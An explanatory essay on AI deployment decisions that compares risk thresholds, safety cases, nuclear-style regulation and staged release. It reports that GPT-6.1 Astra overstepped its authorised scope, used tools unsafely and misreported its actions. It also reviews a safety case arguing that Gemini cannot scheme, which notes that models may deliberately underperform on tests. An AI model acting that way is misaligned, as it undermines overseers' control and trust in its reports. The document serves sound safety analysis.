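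A risk threshold would directly limit how much risk a system may pose. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung see an advantage in making a company state how much risk it accepts before it has a product to defend. But they doubt that anyone can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company could easily adjust an unreliable estimate to fall below the limit. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, base most decisions on those, and give risk estimates more weight as they improve.

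European policy has followed roughly that order. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. Signatories must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but the Code does not specify an acceptable number of deaths or a probability. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues go further, proposing that developers state a risk tolerance, preferably as a number, and derive from it measurable limits for the model's capabilities and for the safeguards. The estimation problem remains because a tenfold error in s in the formula above changes the answer tenfold, and s depends on attackers who adapt.

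A developer may still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, and OpenAI released it anyway. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model was also more likely than two earlier models to attack a supply chain without authorisation.

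### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. In internal tests, it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting its own actions.

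According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, and Jain said that balancing persistence against staying in scope was difficult. An error rate that counts an unfinished task the same as an unauthorised action could hide this trade-off, as accuracy did for the triage systems. OpenAI instead treated scope and honesty as requirements that better task performance could not offset, which is close to what Koopman and Widen propose for cars.

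Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then, OpenAI had cut off internet access for its most capable systems and resumed training them after a pause that followed a separate incident. The new model is again at the critical level for cybersecurity, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says it is OpenAI's first public model rated high for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. In the reported remarks, Jain gave no number for the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, so outsiders can't tell from them how much better the next version had to be.

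### What a safety case must contain

A developer can give outsiders more to examine by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Cieslik and colleagues divide a safety case into a goal, an argument and evidence. The evidence may come from the design, the development process or past experience. Each goal has to be broken down until someone can measure whether the system meets it.

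Google DeepMind published such an argument in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is overseeing it. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model lacked the necessary abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with little contact with the company beyond an initial clarification and comments on a draft.

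They could not tell whether the case had supported a real decision or was a research exercise. The case did not define severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without those details, a reviewer can't judge how much damage a failure could do.

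The argument also depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. As with the risk reports that Ord and colleagues discussed, better tests of the model would not reduce the chance that this premise is wrong.

Barrett and colleagues found two possible counterexamples, in which ordinary oversight failed without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a full counterexample. Both failures were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make sabotage look like an ordinary change. That may take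 some stealth, but DeepMind's case offers little evidence that it takes the stealth of a highly skilled human.

The reviewers also considered how much the tests show. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model without the dangerous abilities would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with them would fail half the time, because the tests miss the relevant skill or the model deliberately does badly. Someone who was 50% confident that the abilities were absent should be only 66% confident after seeing the model fail. Barrett and colleagues didn't give such figures because they considered them too subjective. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in deployment.

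DeepMind had listed objections that could defeat the argument, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers wanted more evidence about how the company develops and oversees its systems, since regulators in aviation and nuclear power do not rely on product tests alone. They also wanted to know when the case would expire. The argument depends partly on the system lacking situational awareness, which the developer is working to increase because it makes the product more useful.

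None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as a check on the developer's bias, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. The review took six people about one day a week for three months and covered a single round of comments. That is longer than the seven weeks OpenAI took to release GPT-6.2 Astra after shelving its predecessor.

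## How should a decision-maker weigh the criteria?

A hospital could have test results and a safety case for both System P and System Q, know every legal limit that applies, and still not know which system to use. Q has the lower expected risk, while P does better on most of the tail criteria. The method the decision-maker uses to weigh these results can matter as much as the results.

### Scores, limits and judgement

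The simplest method is a weighted score. The hospital picks several criteria, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

S(h) = w₁ × R(h) + w₂ × CVaR(h) + …

The decision-maker chooses the system with the lowest score. Suppose the score is the mean loss plus w times the CVaR over the worst 0.1% of cases. P scores 0.010 + 1.0w and Q scores 0.009 + 5.0w, so Q is chosen only if w is below 0.00025. A committee that sets w to 0.001, which sounds tiny, has already chosen P and may not realise it. A score also lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on any other, so enough avoided minor harms can offset a death. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that this happened.

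To make criteria comparable, people often rescale each one so the best option scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A vendor can exploit this by adding an option nobody would buy. The table gives equal weight to the mean loss and the chance of a severe failure within a year, and lower scores are better.

| Options on the list | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| P, Q and a system with a mean of 0.020 and Q's 63% chance | 0.09 | 1 |
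| P, Q and a system with a mean of 0.0095 and a near-certain severe failure | 1 | 0.63 |

P and Q have not changed, but the first decoy makes P win and the second makes Q win. The hospital can prevent this by setting the scales before it sees the options.

A second method sets limits first and compares averages afterwards. The hospital rejects any system that breaks a limit and picks the lowest expected risk from the rest:

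minimise R(h), subject to g₁(h) ≤ c₁, g₂(h) ≤ c₂, …

Koopman and Widen's constraints on driverless cars work in this way, so no amount of convenience can make up for a breach. However, the method treats a system that barely passes the same as one that passes easily, and it separates systems that are almost equally safe. With a limit of 1.25 severe failures per million cases, a system at 1.24 passes and one at 1.26 fails, although they differ by only 0.02 failures per million cases. The limit also leads to more ordinary harm, which nobody notices unless somebody calculates it.

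Developers can also game limits. A developer can split a large change into ten small ones that each pass, or define "severe" so that awkward cases fall just below the threshold. It can also keep submitting versions until one passes. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing a test and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 passes. A regulator therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one under review.

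The third method is structured judgement, in which a panel works through a fixed list of questions and then decides. A panel can consider things that are hard to quantify, such as a vendor's habit of reporting faults late. But its members may not know what swayed them, and another panel could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Anyone who picks the members, or tells them early which answer management wants, has considerable influence over the result. It helps if members write down their own views before discussing the case, and if the panel states what evidence would have changed its mind.

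### A worked example from nuclear power

American nuclear regulators combine numerical limits with structured judgement, and they don't use a weighted score. When the operator of a licensed plant wants to change its design or operation, for example by testing some valves less often, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide whether the change is safe enough. Regulatory Guide 1.174 is the usual name for the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which sets out five principles for such changes:

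1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in calculated risk is small.
5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

The main number used in the fourth principle is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core.

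| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the request, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave, every figure is ten times lower.

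The operator compares its mean estimate with these limits, so the method uses expected value, but a good result on the fourth principle doesn't excuse a bad one on the second. The NRC's reason is that defence in depth guards against failures that nobody has foreseen and that are therefore missing from the calculations. A risk model is also uncertain in ways that are hard to average over. Analysts can put a probability distribution on a pump's failure rate, but they have no method for estimating how much a badly run organisation adds to the risk. Where a modelling choice is doubtful, the NRC wants the operator to look for reasonable alternatives that would make the result worse, and to show that the proposed change would generally still be acceptable.

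Several of the rules make gaming harder. The NRC tracks the cumulative effect of changes, so an operator can't get a large increase approved in small pieces. An operator that bundles changes should not offset more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The NRC has also deliberately blurred the boundaries in the table, which leaves room for judgement on both sides of a line. But when operators approve their own changes, a result above the limit counts as a failure. This distinction between reviewed and self-approved changes seems sensible for AI too, since developers make most deployment decisions themselves.

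The NRC concedes that it could have allowed operators to drop every measure not needed for adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because of the remaining uncertainties, and because new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry.

In the hospital example, Q would fare worse under this approach than under expected value. Core damage frequency counts only severe accidents, so the hospital's equivalent is the rate of severe failures, which rises from zero when Q replaces P. The NRC would want the hospital to describe the 5,000 minor harms avoided each year and show that they are in proportion to the added danger, but avoiding those harms would not cancel the danger.

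The numbers are the hardest part to borrow. A nuclear operator can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves and a map of how those failures combine, but nobody has such a map for a large neural network. The other four principles depend much less on having one.

In July, the NRC (2026) proposed its broadest revision of reactor licensing in decades, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said removes "unnecessary conservatism". According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the changes would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or about $0.8 billion if future savings are discounted at 7% a year. Power Magazine reported that Nieh hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

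In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly supports the proposal, noting that it keeps both defence in depth and safety margins. The proposal would also let operators make some changes without NRC approval if the calculated increase in core damage frequency is below 1 in 2,000,000 a year. But the committee warns that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new weaknesses.

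Under draft guidance, a reactor that complies with the regulations automatically counts as having adequate defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepts this for the large water-cooled reactors the NRC wrote the regulations for, but doubts that it holds for new designs with different coolants and little operating history. This criticism applies equally to machine learning, because a checklist based on past accidents may leave out the ways a new technology fails.

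### Four engineering strategies

A decision-maker can also ask the developer for a safer system. Möller and Hansson collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four strategies. Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a machine learning counterpart to each strategy.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. Filling an airship with helium, which can't burn, is better than filling it with hydrogen and adding equipment to stop it igniting. In machine learning, the hazard is often a misleading pattern in the data. Developers can use a model simple enough for people to read and delete the rules that make no sense, or they can leave out inputs that don't cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't think explaining a complicated model afterwards is enough, because the explanation isn't the rule the model actually follows. The simpler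 model may score lower on the test, though some of the lost accuracy may have come from misleading patterns like the chest drains.

Safety reserves are extra capacity beyond what the designer expects to need. Engineers express a reserve as a factor, as with the bridge designed for twice its maximum load, or as a margin, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. For a model, let θ stand for whatever the developer doesn't know, and let R*(θ) be the lowest risk that anyone could achieve if θ were known. The two versions are then

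factor: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ)/R*(θ)

margin: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

The margin is the maximum regret, which narrowly favoured P (0.005 against 0.007) when Q's rate of severe failures was between 0 and 3 per million. The factor favours Q, because Q's risk is at most 0.017/0.010 = 1.7 times the lowest achievable risk, while P's can be 0.010/0.005 = 2 times. "Keep a reserve" is therefore incomplete as a rule until it specifies whether to subtract or divide, since the hospital's choice depends on which it does. Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest a factor for fairness, under which a protected group's risk of harm may be at most 5/4 of everyone else's. In the earlier clinic, Model A's error rate for patients with an unusual anatomy was 30 times the rate for other patients.

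A system fails safely if it causes no harm when it stops working as intended, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. For a classifier, this usually means passing the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh would do that for every case with a rare combination of features, regardless of the model's confidence. People can't step in within milliseconds, so a fast system needs a safe action it can take by itself. The National Academies give the example of a car whose cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. Slowing down as the car approaches reduces the danger and gives its cameras a better view.

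Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system itself, such as training, audits and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include software that guides inexperienced users through setting up a model, and open data, which lets outsiders look for problems. These safeguards are often the cheapest, but they depend on people to keep following them. The NRC prefers engineered protection for this reason, and wants operators to justify any procedure that makes up for weaker equipment. People may also adjust to a safer system by taking less care. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes.

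### Why independence matters

Hansson describes Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and buries them deep in rock. By the usual standards of risk analysis, the canister makes some of the other barriers unnecessary, but the engineers include them in case the copper fails for a reason nobody has thought of.

This works only if the same unforeseen reason doesn't also defeat the clay. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

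βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. The shared cause accounts for only 5% of failures, but it makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. The first term is larger whenever β is above roughly 0.1%.

Adding a third barrier of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. A much weaker barrier of a different kind can help more. If it fails once in 100 demands, but never for the same reason as the others, it reduces the joint failure rate to about 5 in 10 million.

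In machine learning, the layers of protection often share a cause of failure. A developer may train a chatbot and the filter that checks it on similar text, and a doctor who sees a model's diagnosis before looking at the scan may repeat its mistake. Engineers can address the shared cause or whatever lets it affect several layers. The NRC suggests equipment that works on different physical principles or comes from different manufacturers. For a model, the equivalent would be a check that uses other information, such as a blood test instead of a second reading of the same scan. Adding a second company's model is weaker protection, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

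To measure β, an engineer has to check whether the second barrier holds when the first fails. Showing with 95% confidence that β is below 5% takes 59 failures of the first barrier with no failures of the second. A developer can create failures of the first barrier by feeding the filter harmful answers that the chatbot would rarely give.

### What waiting costs

Extra barriers and longer tests take time, and meanwhile people are still harmed by whatever they already use. The best-known attempt to measure the harm from delay is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND. It compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The scenarios vary in how much people drive, how fast driverless cars spread and how quickly the cars improve. In the short term, the 10% policy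 saved more lives in nearly every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in every scenario, in many cases over half a million more.

A simplified version shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads. Under the early policy, a company releases cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, and they improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years. Their share of all driving grows by 5 percentage points a year. Under the late policy, the company waits ten years and releases cars that are 90% safer, and their share then grows at the same rate.

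| Lives saved | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 73,000 | 0 |
| Years 11–20 | 279,000 | 99,000 |
| Total | 352,000 | 99,000 |

Most of the early policy's advantage comes in the second decade, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but far more of them are on the road under the early one. The result therefore depends mainly on what happens after release. If the early cars had never become more than 10% safer, they would have saved only 42,000 lives in 20 years, and waiting would have been better. Waiting would also have been better if crashes in the first years had put people off, so that the cars' share grew by less than about 1.4 percentage points a year.

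RAND's argument is strong for a product that improves with use and that people will keep accepting. It is much weaker for a system whose failures could happen all at once, because RAND's model covers only separate crashes. The choice between the three policies may also be less stark than it seems, because Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries is already 82% below the human rate. If the same were true of deaths, Waymo would pass the 75% bar.

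### The argument over precaution

Supporters of delay often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its mild form, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. In its strong form, nobody may introduce a technology that might cause serious harm until it has been shown to be safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. It forbids the hospital to adopt Q, which might kill somebody, but also to keep P if some of the minor harms that Q would prevent might turn serious. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they overlook some of the dangers. A new machine's victims are easier to imagine than the patients it would have helped.

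*Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (Sandin et al., 2002) defends the principle by pointing out that decision-makers can also apply it to precautions, and reject those that might do serious harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel turned a similar idea into a test of consistency in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). A version of the principle strict enough to require a precaution must not also forbid it. A hospital that rejects Q because of a mere possibility of harm would fail this test if it ignored equally speculative harms from P.

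Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that decision-makers should choose the option with the best worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the alternatives. He adds that they should consider only realistic threats. The hospital doesn't meet these conditions, because it has an upper limit on Q's failure rate and sparing 5,000 people a minor harm every year is a gain worth caring about. A developer might meet them if releasing a model a month early would bring modest benefits and a small but unknown chance of mass deaths.

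Sunstein's view is fairly close to Gardiner's, because he accepts special caution about catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as people also weigh the downsides of that caution. They still disagree, mostly about how often such cases arise.

### Reversibility, staged release and further tests

An irreversible decision deserves more caution. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when better information is on the way, a reversible option has extra value that a simple comparison of expected outcomes leaves out. The hospital can switch from Q back to P in a day, but it can't undo any harm Q has already done. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies, so it needs stronger evidence than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

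Staged release makes a decision easier to reverse. Suppose Q is far worse than anyone thinks, with 300 severe failures per million cases, the highest rate compatible with 10,000 clean tests, and the hospital needs a week to recognise a severe failure and switch Q off. At full scale, Q handles about 19,000 cases in that week and causes about six additional severe failures. If the hospital starts with 1% of cases, the expected number is 0.06. The NRC similarly expects operators to phase in a change when the analysis is uncertain and the change affects equipment across the plant, partly because such a change could introduce a common cause of failure.

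A small first stage catches gross errors but provides almost no evidence about rare ones. If Q's true rate is 1 per million, a stage with 1% of the cases would produce one severe failure a century on average. The hospital shouldn't treat a first year without a severe failure as evidence that the rate is that low.

Further testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 75% chance that Q never fails severely and a 25% chance that the rate is 3 per million. Q's mean loss is then 0.75 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.017 = 0.008, which is lower than P's 0.010. Testing Q on another million cases would take a year, and keeping P for that year would add 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 to the expected loss. But if the rate is 3 per million, the test has a 95% chance of revealing it, and the hospital would then stay with P. The mean loss after the test is therefore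 about 0.0063, which reduces the expected loss by roughly 1,700 a year compared with deploying Q untested. Testing first gives a lower total expected loss if the hospital will use the chosen system for more than about 1.2 years afterwards.

If the hospital instead thought the two rates equally likely, Q's mean rate would be 0.011, and the hospital would keep P for now even without the test. Delaying the decision to run the test would then have no downside except the resources the test uses.

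### The choice between P and Q

The hospital has a third option, which is to use Q and have a radiologist review its answers. Suppose the review adds 0.002 to the loss of every case, which covers the radiologist's time, and catches 90% of severe failures before they harm anyone. If s is Q's rate of severe failures, the mean is

0.005 + 0.002 + 0.1 × s × 4,000

| | P | Q | Q with review |
|---|---|---|---|
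| Mean, if Q has no severe failures | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0070 |
| Mean, at 1 severe failure per million | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.0074 |
| Mean, at 3 per million | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.0082 |
| Maximum regret | 0.005 | 0.0088 | 0.0020 |
| Yearly chance of a severe failure, at 3 per million | 0 | 95% | 26% |

Q with review has a lower mean than P at every rate in the range, so the hospital no longer needs to know the rate to choose between them. More testing could only help it decide whether to keep the review, which is worthwhile if the rate is above about 0.56 per million.

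The decision now depends on the 90% catch rate, which is much easier to check than Q's failure rate. If Q makes 3 severe failures per million, the upper end of the range, the review has to catch at least 75% of them for Q to match P. The hospital can test this by putting scans with known severe errors into the radiologists' queue. If they catch 45 out of 50, it can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is at least about 80%. This test takes 50 scans, while measuring Q's failure rate takes millions. The planted errors do have to resemble the ones Q makes. At 3 failures per million, the review can lapse on about a fifth of cases, for example at night, before P becomes the better choice.

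The review also lets the hospital monitor Q's rate of severe failures. If that rate is 3 per million, the radiologists should catch between two and three severe failures in a year, and the hospital can learn from each one without a patient being harmed. If they caught none in a year, the upper end of the range would start to look unlikely.

The hospital should choose Q with review based on expected risk, worst-case mean and regret. A strict limit on severe failures could still rule it out, because the upper estimate of the yearly chance of a severe failure is 26% even with review. If the hospital allows at most a 5% chance, the review would have to catch 98.3% of severe failures, or Q would have to pass nearly 6 million test cases without one.

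Before applying such a limit, the hospital should calculate how much it would add to the total loss. Staying with P instead of switching to Q adds 1,800 to 3,000 a year. Even if Q's rate of severe failures is at the upper end of its range, staying with P is better on average only if a severe failure is at least 10,000 times as bad as a minor harm, rather than the 4,000 times that the hospital first assumed. If Q's rate is 1 per million, the ratio must be at least 30,000. Some people would accept those ratios for a death. Others would keep the limit because they don't think benefits to many patients can justify killing one. Either position is defensible, but the hospital needs to do the calculation to know which one it holds.

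### What to write down

When a request comes close to its limits, the NRC wants the operator to explain which parts of the plant contribute most to the risk, what earlier changes add up to, how much extra work the change gives the staff, and whether the operator could get the same benefit with less risk. A record of a decision to deploy a machine learning system should answer similar questions:

- What will people use if nobody deploys this system, and how much harm does that do?
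- Who could suffer a severe failure, and are they the same people who benefit?
- Which limits did the decision-maker set before seeing the results, and what does each one cost in ordinary harm?
- Which estimate would reverse the decision if it were wrong, and how wrong would it have to be?
- What single cause could defeat both the system and its safeguards?
- How many earlier versions failed the same tests?
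- Who is monitoring the system, what would make them switch it off, and how long would that take?
- Who disagreed with the decision, and why?
- On what date, or after what change to the system, does the approval expire?
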